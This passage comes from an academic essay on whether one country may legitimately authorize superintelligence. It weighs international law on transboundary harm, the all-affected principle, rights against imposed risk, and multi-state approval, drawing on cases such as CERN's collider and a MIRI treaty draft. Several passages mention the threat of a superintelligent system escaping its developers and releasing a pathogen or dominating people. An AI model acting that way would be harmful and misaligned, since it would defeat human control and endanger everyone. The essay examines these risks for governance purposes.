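If consultations fail, the country may go ahead without the other states' consent, though it must still take their interests into account. The Commission's reason is that an affected state might negotiate in bad faith to block a useful project, a danger that an arbitral tribunal had recognized in the Lake Lanoux case between France and Spain. This makes sense for a dam or a chemical plant, but with superintelligence, every other government could object sincerely and the procedure would still leave the decision to the country that expected to gain most.

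A defender of this view can answer that the duty of care limits what the country may decide. The International Law Commission says that more hazardous activities require greater care, and that states must reduce the possibility of harm to the lowest point if they cannot prevent it. During the drafting, some governments worried that balancing interests would weaken the duty of due diligence. According to a Commission record, the special rapporteur thought that balancing only defined the obligation in a mutually acceptable way, without weakening it.

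The dispute is over whether proper care can ever require a country to refuse permission. Suppose engineers do everything they can and a 1 per cent risk of extinction remains. On one reading, the country has minimized the risk and may proceed. On a stricter reading, the surest way to minimize the risk is not to build the system, and a good government would not accept a remaining danger of that size. The articles do not set a maximum level of risk, but they leave room for the stricter reading. They preserve the rights of affected states even after consultations fail, and those states can argue later that international law prohibited the activity all along.

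The stricter reading gives the shopkeeper a much better reason to accept the procedure, because the legislature could not impose whatever danger it liked after merely hearing her objections. Under the other reading, she is promised only that the people endangering her will do their best.

The law is clearer about a government that does nothing. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other raiders for the Confederacy, and the United States later demanded compensation. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. In 1872 the arbitrators objected that this ignored a neutral state's duty to amend inadequate laws. After a fire at the Sandoz chemical works polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland admitted that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry properly. If an AI company caused a disaster abroad,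 its home government could not defend itself by saying that parliament had never given it the power to intervene.

### Harm that travels through software

The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy, which would have made the subject unmanageable. The Commission also requires the harm to result from some physical quality of the activity. A data centre is physical, but if it led to deaths in Lagos, its heat and noise would not be the cause.

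The Commission's example of a weapons stockpile suggests which risks the articles might cover. They cover the risk that the weapons will explode by accident, but not the risk that somebody will use them in a war, because that use is not a consequence of storing them. By analogy, the articles would probably not cover a government's use of superintelligence to dominate its rivals. A system that escaped its developers and released a pathogen looks more like an accidental explosion, although the danger would come from the system's decisions rather than from explosive material. Economic ruin or the gradual loss of political control would fall outside the articles, even if it left people abroad worse off than many industrial accidents would.

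This problem is less serious for the no-harm rule as a whole. The Commission was limiting its own project, and the Corfu Channel judgment refers to the rights of other states without mentioning physical consequences. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, recommended that states not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts through computer networks. But the group called this a voluntary norm, so a state that permitted dangerous AI could still dispute how far the binding rule extends.

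### Judging care after a catastrophe

Courts usually examine a state's care after something has gone wrong. The prospect of a judgment and a large bill encourages governments to be careful, but human extinction would leave no judges to decide whether the state had made reasonable efforts and nobody to pay compensation. The Commission prefers prevention because compensation often cannot restore what people have lost.

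If no catastrophe followed, that would be little evidence that the legislature had acted responsibly. A reckless project with a 1 per cent risk of disaster will end without one 99 times out of 100, and its backers can then say that events proved them right. To judge the decision fairly, a court would have to look at what the legislature knew and did at the time of the vote.

In principle a court could do this in advance, since Pulp Mills shows that a state can break its procedural duties before anyone proves damage. But Argentina sued in May 2006, failed that July to get an order halting the work, and won its partial victory in April 2010, when the mill had been operating for more than two years. In addition, the World Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. So even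 if other countries are right about American duties, they might have no court that could hear their case in time.

Benvenisti's proposal helps a little here, because a domestic court or a parliamentary committee can enforce a duty to hear foreigners before the decision. Congress could write the duty into its own law, for example by making a licence invalid until the government had answered every foreign objection. Whether it did so would still depend on American voters.

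### A duty to regulate AI already?

International law may already require governments to act on the risks of AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, begin with the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at Rio in 1992, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The paper argues that the principle has since spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and now applies to dangerous technology in general. An international tribunal has held that due diligence requires states to respond to plausible indications of potential risk, even when the evidence is insufficient. On this reading, governments could not justify waiting by pointing to experts' disagreement about AI.

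The second part of Druzin and colleagues' argument rests on the right to life. Human rights law forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from foreseeable threats, including natural disasters and the activities of private companies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to waste sites and reservoirs that might endanger people nearby. The Inter-American Court has said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad. Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments must license and supervise AI development that might threaten human life. They prefer to rely on human rights law partly because its tribunals can hear complaints.

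The first part is open to challenge, and they cite some of the authorities against it themselves. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers still disagreed about whether precaution was a general principle of international law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has limited it to the environment. They also discuss at length a practical objection from critics such as John McGinnis, who say that regulation would sacrifice definite benefits to prevent a speculative harm. In reply they cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who is a well-known critic of the precautionary principle but accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a convincing argument for the policy, but it does not show that states have agreed to be bound by the principle.

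The right to life is a firmer basis, since almost every state accepts it, but the case law gives the argument less support than it needs. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait Islanders. The UN Human Rights Committee did not find a violation of the right to life, partly because the threats from rising seas were ten to fifteen years away, which gave Australia time to act. The right is even harder to apply to people abroad. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal sue other European governments over their emissions. The United States has accepted neither the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction nor the procedure by which individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee, so the shopkeeper could not bring a case against it before either body.

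Druzin and colleagues also argue that no legitimate aim could be proportionate to human extinction. That is true of extinction itself, but a legislature that accepts a 1 per cent risk of extinction is accepting a risk, and governments accept some risk of death whenever they permit cars or reservoirs. To show that the risk is disproportionate, one would have to compare it with the benefits and with safer ways of getting them.

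Even if they are right about the duty, a national legislature could fulfil it by passing a strict licensing law. Their argument rules out government inaction, but it does not require any government to obtain foreign consent. They also suggest a tougher rule, under which regulators should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms. They concede that shifting the burden of proof to developers lacks sufficient international support, and the World Court declined to shift the burden in Pulp Mills. A rule about products would also come too late for a system that escaped during development. If governments extended the rule to development, it would resemble the demand in the October 2025 open letter for scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe. It would still not meet the letter's other demand, for public consent.

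## The view that people exposed to the risk must agree to it

On a stricter view, Congress could not legitimately permit superintelligence until the people it endangers, such as a shopkeeper in Lagos, had agreed. Some people reach this view from democratic theory, arguing that she should have a say in any decision that affects her. Others reach it from the ethics of risk, arguing that nobody may put her life in serious danger without her permission. If she objects, a majority could outvote her under the first argument but not under the second.

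### A say for everyone affected

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from a giant gun. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Fung and Gray (2024) use the story in *The All-Affected Principle* to introduce a volume on democratic theory. In the novel, Texas is too libertarian to care and the federal government is too dysfunctional to act. Fung and Gray ask readers to imagine instead a well-governed United States whose people expect to gain and fully support the project, and to consider whether the people it harms in other countries should have any say. In the novel, some of those countries' governments send spies, and one sends soldiers, because they have no democratic way to protect their interests.

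Under the all-affected principle, people exposed to a risk should have a say in whether to accept it. The idea goes back to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all alike must be approved by all. The maxim originally concerned guardians who shared responsibility for a ward. The political scientist Robert Dahl revived the idea in 1970. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it might entitle Latin Americans to vote in US elections.

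Robert Goodin accepted conclusions of that sort in an influential 2007 article. Sharman (2025) explains his reasoning in *Recognising differentiated affectedness within a global demos*, a study of the UN climate talks. Goodin argues that people based electorates on territory because neighbours' interests are usually closely connected, so where people live is a rough guide to which decisions affect them. If he is right, borders should stop mattering when a decision affects people on both sides of them. He therefore concludes, as mentioned earlier, that everyone in the world should have a vote on everything, through representatives.

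In a later chapter for Fung and Gray's volume, Goodin ties political authority to how densely people interact. This standard suits trade better than superintelligence, because an American AI company's project could kill the shopkeeper even if she has never dealt with the company.

Other defenders of the principle want to limit it to important effects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, argues that a person's claim to be included in a decision grows with the threat to her essential interests, which he defines as governing her own life and developing her abilities. A worldwide vote on everything follows only if every effect counts equally. He prefers separate bodies for separate problems and regards the Paris climate agreement as a step towards one.

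Warren uses the same limit to answer an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several men want to marry a woman who loves someone else. Her choice affects them deeply, but giving them a vote on it would take away her control of her own life. An AI company could not use this example to defend itself, because the woman's choice does not endanger the men's lives.

Giving people influence in proportion to their stake usually helps those with the most to lose, such as islanders facing rising seas. Extinction would take everyone's life, so counting each life equally would give the country of 345 million in the earlier example about 4 per cent of the influence over a decision it now makes alone. If stakes were measured in years of life instead, young children would have the largest claims, and no country lets them vote.

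Fung and Gray, however, count more than voting as influence. They include speaking in a council, protesting, and laws that make officials review how their decisions affect other people. Someone could therefore accept the all-affected principle and ask for little more than the hearing that Benvenisti already recommends. Sharman's account of the climate talks suggests that a hearing might achieve little. The organisers have created new observer groups and agenda items for some badly affected people, but the huge attendance at the 2023 conference in Dubai made it harder for many marginalised groups to get attention.

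Even a vote by everyone exposed to the risk would give the shopkeeper little protection. If 60 per cent of humanity supported the project, she would face the same 1 per cent risk as if Congress had decided alone. Anna Stilz, a critic of the principle in Fung and Gray's volume, observes that minorities may lack the votes to defend important interests, and that people in a global electorate may lack the information to vote well. In the same volume, Joseph Carens argues that on immigration, what governments decide matters more than who takes part in the decision. If that is also true of decisions about extinction risks, it would be better to limit what any electorate can approve than to enlarge the electorate.

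### Being affected and being bound

The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or coerces. It explains why a government must give its taxpayers a vote but need not give one to everyone whose exports are hurt by its tariffs. A law permitting superintelligence would not order the shopkeeper to do anything, so she would seem to have no claim to a say in it.

Warren objects that this principle is tidy but misses much of what now matters to self-government, because many of the forces that shape people's lives come from outside their own state. The principle also implies, oddly, that a foreigner would have a better claim to a say if Congress taxed her one dollar than if it exposed her to a 1 per cent chance of death.

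The all-subjected principle might cover superintelligence. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh has argued that border controls coerce the foreigners they keep out, so those foreigners should have a say in the controls. A state that would use force against anyone trying to shut down its superintelligence project coerces outsiders in much the same way.

A successful project might also give the system, or its owners, power over everyone. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that even a superintelligence with limited authority would fail basic tests of legitimacy, partly because people could not follow its reasoning. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. On this view, a vote to build such a system would subject the whole world to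 that kind of power, however kindly the system behaved. But the argument does not cover a system that escaped and released a pathogen, since it could kill the shopkeeper without ever governing her.

### A right not to be put in grave danger

If a man fires a gun towards a shopkeeper's house with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing her, he wrongs her even if he misses and all his neighbours voted to let him do it. Many people say this is because she has a right not to have grave risks imposed on her. On this argument, no electorate could waive that right for her, even one she belongs to.

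The AI researcher Stuart Russell made a similar comparison when he said it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune 2026). A revolver with one bullet in six chambers carries a 17 per cent risk, much higher than the 1 per cent in the example, but some people in the industry think the real risk is closer to 17 per cent. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent in response to Jacob Coxon, a colleague at Anthropic who resigned in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Marks added that the more senior employees were more worried.

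These beliefs matter morally even if they turn out to be wrong. Someone who thinks his project may kill strangers cannot excuse it as an ordinary activity whose danger he could not foresee. Unlike the shopkeeper, the companies' employees at least chose to work there and are paid for it.

The main difficulty is that nearly everything people do puts someone else at risk. If the right to refuse covered every risk, driving would require the consent of everyone the driver might hit, cooking in a flat would require the consent of everyone in the building, and ordinary life would stop. Limiting the right to grave risks avoids this, but someone still has to decide what counts as grave. Nozick, a strong defender of individual rights, admitted that it was hard to see how his own tradition could draw that line in a principled way.

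### Why a driver does not have to ask

Philosophers have tried to explain why people may drive without first asking every pedestrian for consent. If their explanations also worked for superintelligence, Congress would not have to ask everyone exposed to the risk before authorizing it.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, proposed in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". A pedestrian puts up with the danger from other people's cars, and in return she can drive, take a bus or have her shopping delivered. Each person imposes some risk on the others, and everyone is better off than if nobody drove.

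The same bargain would be disastrous with superintelligence. If the country of 345 million may take a 1 per cent risk with everyone's life, other countries should be free to do the same. If all 193 members of the United Nations each took one such risk, and the risks were independent, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be 0.99<sup>193</sup>, or about 14 per cent. In practice, most countries could not use this freedom because few could build superintelligence.

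Hansson does not require people to exchange identical risks. A defender of the project could offer Nigerians something else in return, such as free access to any medicines it produced. If the offer was generous and reliable, the arrangement might work to their advantage, but it would be hard to call equitable if one side had set all the terms.

Nozick considered whether people could impose risks on others if they paid compensation. One possibility is to pay only those who are harmed, as a driver's insurer does after an accident. This fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

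The other possibility is to pay everyone for bearing the risk, whether or not disaster follows. American regulators typically value preventing one death at about $13 million, a figure based largely on the extra pay workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. At that rate, a 1 per cent risk of death would cost $130,000 a person. Paying the 7.96 billion people outside the country would cost about $1,000 trillion, more than eight times what the world economy produces in a year. The total might be higher, because people usually want proportionally more to accept a large risk than a tiny one. Economists often use lower values in poorer countries, which would reduce the total but would also value the shopkeeper's life below an American's.

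A successful superintelligence might create enough wealth to pay even this. But the money would come only after the gamble had succeeded, and the shopkeeper would have to trust a foreign government to hand it over.

Contractualism takes a different approach. It holds that people should act only on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In 2015 the philosopher Johann Frick defended a version that judges a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. About a thousand children would probably die if doctors used the second vaccine, but Frick concludes that they may use it because it gives every child better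 prospects in advance. Driving passes a similar test if almost everyone gains more from a world with cars than they lose through the risk.

This is the most promising defence of the superintelligence project, because it is sometimes reasonable for an individual to accept a 1 per cent risk of death. The average American has roughly that chance of dying in a road accident over a lifetime. A person with 40 years left to live would lose about five months of life expectancy, so a project that would otherwise give her an extra year of healthy life might be worth the risk. Someone dying of cancer might accept a much higher risk.

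But the project must be acceptable to each person, including those with the most to lose. A healthy child in a country that receives none of the benefits would still bear the risk, and could reasonably reject the project. Contractualism is stricter here than a calculation of total benefits. In the earlier example, the world as a whole could gain even if foreigners got nothing, as long as each citizen's benefit was more than 24 times the expected loss to each person. Under Frick's test, no benefit to Americans would be large enough to justify the risk to the child.

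She also has a better alternative than the children in Frick's example, who will die if doctors do nothing. She would probably live for decades without superintelligence. If waiting ten years would make superintelligence much safer, she could reject the early project even if it offered her some benefit.

Frick also holds that each stage of a plan must be justifiable to everyone when it is carried out, given what is known by then. If the estimated risk rose from 1 per cent to 10 per cent during development, a government could not rely on an old agreement and would have to justify continuing.

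His test is limited when the risk is extinction, because it considers only each person's own prospects. Each person faces a 1 per cent chance of death whether 83 million randomly chosen people are certain to die or there is a 1 per cent chance that all 8.3 billion will. Yet the second case could also end every family, language and country, along with all later generations, and the test leaves most of that out.

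### Who says humanity must consent

Rost says prominent researchers have argued that developing superintelligence without the explicit consent of all humanity is an "impermissible imposition". He cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre, as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The cited works support the claim less directly than Rost suggests.

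Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, comes closest to this view. He argues against building superintelligence now, and says any later decision to build it should be a deliberate choice "by humanity as a whole" and not just a result of competition among companies and countries. He also wants strong safety guarantees and a "meaningful global dialogue" first. But he expects people to control AI through their governments, and does not say that each person must agree. Rost's reference list gives his essay the wrong subtitle, which describes superintelligence without humanity's consent as theft. The actual subtitle is about closing the gates to such systems and what to build instead.

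Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. If they are right, building it that way would be a terrible idea even if everyone on Earth had agreed to it.

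The treaty proposal also quotes the October 2025 open letter, which calls for "strong public buy-in" before governments lift a prohibition. Browne, writing for RUSI, calls this consent, but buy-in is weaker, because a public can support a project even when many of its members object. Consent in the moral sense has to come from the person at risk. The campaigners' demands therefore fit a collective decision by humanity better than an individual right to refuse.

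### What a refusal would cost

Refusing a technology also affects foreigners. In Stephenson's novel, stopping the billionaire would save some people from storms but leave others to face rising seas. A ban on superintelligence might similarly deprive a patient in Nairobi of a drug that would have saved her life, though she never agreed to the ban either.

Delaying superintelligence could lead to a very large number of deaths. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a delay of less than three years would lead to as many deaths as the 83 million expected from a 1 per cent risk of extinction. For a 10 per cent risk, the equivalent delay is about 27 years. These figures assume enormous benefits that nobody has demonstrated, but people who take speculative dangers seriously cannot dismiss the benefits merely for being speculative. The treaty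 proposal concedes that its terms would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities.

The all-affected principle does not clearly resolve this objection. Boudou's *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle* argues that the principle is meant to let outsiders act on the effects they face, including beneficial ones, rather than to prevent those effects. On this view, the patient in Nairobi has as good a claim to be heard as the shopkeeper in Lagos. Boudou would give priority to basic interests such as security and health, but both women have those interests at stake. Both should therefore have a say, but the principle does not determine what should happen if they disagree.

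The moral argument does supply an answer, because it rests on the distinction between harming people and failing to help them. The shopkeeper has a right that others not endanger her, whereas the patient normally has no right that they invent a drug for her, least of all by a method that might kill everyone else. Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to those they restrict, as when a society stops a person with epilepsy from driving. He framed this rule to exclude people who want to play Russian roulette on others. A utilitarian would reject the distinction between harming and not helping, and would compare the expected deaths.

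Safer AI might reduce the conflict. Aguirre recommends powerful AI tools that do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and he expects them to transform medicine and speed up science. If they provided most of the benefits, the patient would lose much less from a ban on superintelligence. He does not show how much of the benefit they could provide, though, and someone who hopes to see ageing reversed in her lifetime may doubt that the tools would arrive in time.

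### One person's refusal

Requiring everyone's consent would let a single person block the technology. Even if only one person in a million refused, 8,300 people would have to be won over. Some might refuse out of spite or demand a fortune to change their minds. Requiring actual unanimity would therefore amount to a permanent ban, however safe the technology became.

A doctor can usually respect one patient's refusal and still treat the others, but nobody can exempt the shopkeeper from a risk of extinction. Either she has to accept a danger she refused, or everyone else has to give up the project because of her. A defender of individual consent might accept giving up the project if the risk is 1 per cent, since the right to refuse would mean little if it disappeared whenever enough people found it inconvenient. That position is harder to defend if the risk is one in a billion and the benefits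 are certain.

Contractualism protects people exposed to the risk without giving everyone a veto, because it asks whether an objector has a reasonable complaint. A child who bears a serious risk for no benefit would stop the project, but a man who refuses because he dislikes Americans would not. However, contractualism doesn't require anyone to ask either of them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If Congress decided what a reasonable Nigerian would accept, the decision would again rest with the country that wanted to go ahead. Consulting Nigerians could at least show whether Congress had guessed correctly.

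Another way to avoid a single veto is to let representatives agree to the risk without a unanimous vote. But they would then be agreeing on behalf of people who had refused. That may be legitimate for other reasons, but not because everyone exposed has consented.

### People who do not yet exist

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born, and no one alive today can consent for them. Sharman notes that the UN climate convention treats climate change as a concern of humankind, which includes future people. If every affected person had to agree, no government could approve anything with long-lasting effects. It could not ban superintelligence either, since later generations might have benefited from it.

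It is not clear that extinction would wrong future people, because people who never exist cannot suffer or complain. The philosopher Derek Parfit also pointed out that large decisions change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. If the project succeeded, most people living two centuries later would probably owe their existence to it. They could hardly say that it had made them worse off, unless their lives were so bad that they would have preferred not to exist.

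Future people's interests still matter, even though these puzzles show that consent cannot be the right standard for them. Parents and guardians decide for babies, who cannot consent, and their authority is limited for that reason. A mother may consent to a risky operation that her baby needs, but she may not enter him in a dangerous experiment to benefit strangers. If people alive today have similar authority over their descendants, even a unanimous vote of humanity would not entitle them to take any risk they liked.

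People alive today could leave the decision open for their descendants. Aguirre argues that if humanity refuses superintelligence now, it can still choose to build it later. A long ban would have real drawbacks, and a government strong enough to enforce it might be hard to remove. But later generations could at least try to lift the ban, which would be impossible if a superintelligence project had killed everyone.

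## The view that only several states together can authorize

Getting every person's consent to superintelligence is impractical, but a vote in Congress leaves out about 96 per cent of the people at risk. Supporters of joint authorization want a middle course, in which permission takes effect only when several states or legislatures have given it under a rule they agreed beforehand.

On this view, Nigeria would vote on whether to authorize the technology, and the shopkeeper in Lagos could hold its politicians responsible for how they voted. This would give her more than the hearing that Benvenisti recommends. She would not vote in American elections, the decision would not require her individual consent, and each parliament would keep its current electorate.

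Wider approval also changes which losses the voting legislators have to consider. If approval requires states that hold two-thirds of the world's people, one person is unrepresented for every two who are represented, compared with 23 for every one when the country of 345 million decides alone. Even if each legislature considered only its own voters, a project that enriched Americans and endangered everyone else without benefiting them would probably fail, because the other legislatures would have no reason to approve it.

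States have to agree on the approval threshold before anyone proposes a project, because a government could otherwise collect approvals from friendly countries and announce that it had enough. At that stage, states do not know whether they will want to build or to object, so they have some reason to choose a fair threshold. A country that later loses the vote has at least agreed to the procedure, but countries that never joined have not. Their position depends on how treaties can affect non-members.

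### Parallel votes, a treaty body or a shared project

In the simplest method, only national parliaments vote. Governments first agree on a list of countries, a threshold and a common text describing what they would permit. Each country must already ban the activity, because delaying permission restrains nobody where the activity is legal. Each parliament then debates the text and, if it approves, passes an act that does not yet take effect. When enough parliaments have passed the same act, an official certifies the total and the permission starts everywhere on the same day. If a repeal brings the total below the threshold, the permission lapses.

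American states have legislated in this way through the National Popular Vote compact. Its members promise to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once states with a majority of the electors have joined. With parallel votes, however, a parliament can amend its own act to remove the condition. Countries would therefore want the condition in a treaty as well, so that removing it would put a country in breach of international law.

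A treaty body would take the final decision away from national parliaments. A developer would apply through its own government, the body's staff would examine the evidence, and delegates from the member governments would vote. In the European Union's Council, most laws need the support of 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, and outvoted governments must still comply. The International Monetary Fund weights votes largely by economic size. Its biggest decisions need 85 per cent of the vote, and the United States holds more than 16 per cent, so it can block them alone.

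Parliaments would have voted on the treaty, perhaps many years earlier, but not on the particular project. They could keep some control over their delegates. Danish ministers, for example, must get a mandate from a parliamentary committee before important EU votes, and a treaty on superintelligence could require the same of every member.

States could also build the system together. They would pool money, chips and staff in one laboratory, forbid rival projects at home, and appoint a council to decide at each stage whether to continue. Deciding in stages suits a technology whose dangers may become clear only during development, and it fits Frick's requirement that a government justify each stage by what people know at the time. But the council would be judging its own project, and members that had spent billions would find it hard to stop. A treaty body would be better placed to refuse, because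 most of its members would have no money in the project.

### What a two-thirds threshold would require

If approval required states that together hold two-thirds of the world's people, or about 5.53 billion, the three most powerful countries and the European Union would together fall far short.

| In favour | People (millions) | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 345 | 4% |
| European Union | 450 | 5% |
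| China | 1,410 | 17% |
| India | 1,460 | 18% |
| Total | 3,665 | 44% |

They would need another 1.9 billion people, or roughly the next eleven most populous countries, from Indonesia and Pakistan down to the Philippines. Nigeria is among them, so the others would have to seek the support of the shopkeeper's government.

The same threshold gives the two most populous countries, China and India, a joint veto. Together they hold nearly 35 per cent of the world's people, so if both refused, the rest of the world could not reach two-thirds. The United States, with 4 per cent, could block nothing on its own, although the leading AI companies are American. It could stop a project at home by refusing to permit it, but a rule based on population would not give it the veto it would want over projects in China.

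If every state had one vote, small countries would have too much power. Under a two-thirds rule, 129 of the United Nations' 193 members could authorize a technology, and the smallest 129 contain only about a tenth of humanity. Counting only population would let a small group of populous countries decide. A rule could avoid both problems by requiring a majority of states as well as two-thirds of the world's people. The EU similarly counts both states and population.

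Even a two-thirds threshold does not guarantee that most people are in favour. If bare majorities supported the project in countries with two-thirds of the world's people, and everyone elsewhere opposed it, only a third of humanity would support it. Requiring three-quarters support within each approving country would raise the minimum to half.

### A collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth

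Several states have already jointly approved an experiment that some people thought might end the world. Each member state has one vote on the Council of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members were ready to approve the Large Hadron Collider, a machine for smashing protons together at very high energies. Germany and Britain held out because they wanted the host countries, France and Switzerland, to pay more. The Council approved the machine that December. Its member states then had about 440 million people, or 8 per cent of the world's population.

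Critics later warned that the collisions could create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the planet. Others feared strangelets, hypothetical particles that might turn ordinary matter into more strangelets. In 2003, more than eight years after the Council's vote, a study group reported to CERN that it had found no danger. A second group came to the same conclusion in 2008. Four of its five physicists worked at CERN, and a committee of outside scientists endorsed their report.

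The physicists' main argument was that cosmic rays had hit the Earth's atmosphere at even greater energies, and many more times than particles would ever collide in the collider, without destroying the planet. Critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes, and have survived for billions of years.

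In 2010 the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg used the collider to illustrate a general problem with such reviews. If a scientific argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, they said, the chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger than that, and so matter more. They did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

Opponents also went to court. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order to stop the machine. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government in Hawaii because it had contributed $531 million, but the judge dismissed the case that September. An appeals court agreed in 2010, holding that Wagner's fear was speculative and that the United States was only an observer on CERN's Council, with no control over the laboratory. Also in 2010, the German Constitutional Court turned away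 a complaint, saying that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse the complainant from showing how the experiment might cause it.

None of these courts held a full trial of the scientific dispute. The American ruling suggests that a joint project may leave a person at risk with no court that will hear her, if each country's courts say that some other body is in control. CERN also has immunity from lawsuits in its host countries. A shared superintelligence project would need its own tribunal that outsiders could use.

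Evidence from cosmic rays and stars gave people outside Europe a good reason to accept the collider. The votes of 19 governments added little to that reason, since the governments had voted mainly on physics and money. There is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence, so people's reason to accept it would have to depend much more on how it was approved.

### How Wallonia held up a trade agreement

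The trade agreement between the EU and Canada shows how one parliament can obstruct a text that many must approve. In 2016 the European Commission agreed to treat the agreement as a matter for the member states as well as the EU, so national parliaments had to ratify it, as did regional ones in Belgium. Belgium's federal government also needed its regions' permission to sign. On 14 October the parliament of Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking south of the country, voted against giving that permission.

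Wallonia had about 3.6 million people, less than 1 per cent of the population the agreement covered. Its leaders worried about farmers and about special tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments. The signing planned for 27 October did not take place. Belgium's governments then agreed on extra assurances, including a promise to ask the EU's highest court whether the tribunals were lawful. The Walloon parliament gave permission the next day, and the EU and Canada signed on 30 October. In 2019 the court ruled that the tribunals were compatible with EU law.

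Supporters of joint authorization can take some encouragement from this. A small parliament forced much larger governments to answer objections they had dismissed, and the delay lasted only a few days. But a parliament with a veto can also make demands unrelated to the risk. A country might approve a superintelligence project in return for cheaper loans, which would leave its people in just as much danger.

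Most of the agreement took effect provisionally in September 2017, before most parliaments had ratified it, and in 2025 it was still provisional. A provisional start does little harm with tariffs, because governments can restore them. With superintelligence, it could cause the disaster that the remaining parliaments were still debating. The rule would therefore have to forbid development as well as release until the last necessary vote.

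### Proposals for AI

Several writers have proposed that states develop advanced AI jointly. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI and whose members would enforce a ban on everyone else. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model. Its American member began with about 61 per cent of the votes, so it could block any decision and needed only a few partners to approve one. The US government might accept a project with similar voting shares more readily, but people elsewhere would have little reason to regard it as jointly authorized.

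A much more detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published in November 2025. They hope nearly all countries will join, but the draft gives control to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, so each has a veto. The draft bans the largest training runs but includes a small-scale form of joint authorization, in which medium-sized runs anywhere in the coalition need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

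The researchers do not want the ban to be permanent. They say the conditions for lifting it might include a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with several years of success, expert agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. These suggestions appear in the researchers' explanation, but the articles do not make them binding.

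Under the articles, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus. Other members may send it recommendations, which it does not have to adopt, and they attend a review conference every three years. According to the commentary, major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but the amendment article requires only the council's agreement. Unless the council had admitted more members, the United States and China could therefore lift the ban for the whole world, though they govern only about 21 per cent of humanity. The amendment article gives no role to either country's legislature.

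The researchers chose this design because they want the coalition to respond quickly and think no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers. That is a good argument for letting a small council tighten the rules in an emergency. Lifting the ban is less urgent, and it exposes everyone to the danger. The draft could let the council tighten the rules alone but require a much wider vote to relax them.

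A member that disliked the council's decision could not escape it by leaving. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other members could still attack any superintelligence project it started. If the council had voted to permit superintelligence, leaving would not protect the country's people either.

Canadian politicians are campaigning for negotiations of this kind. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 MPs and senators supported it at the start, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The supporters include Liberals and Conservatives, and Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs. The statement justifies the ban as a way to protect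 Canadians and does not mention who could later lift it.

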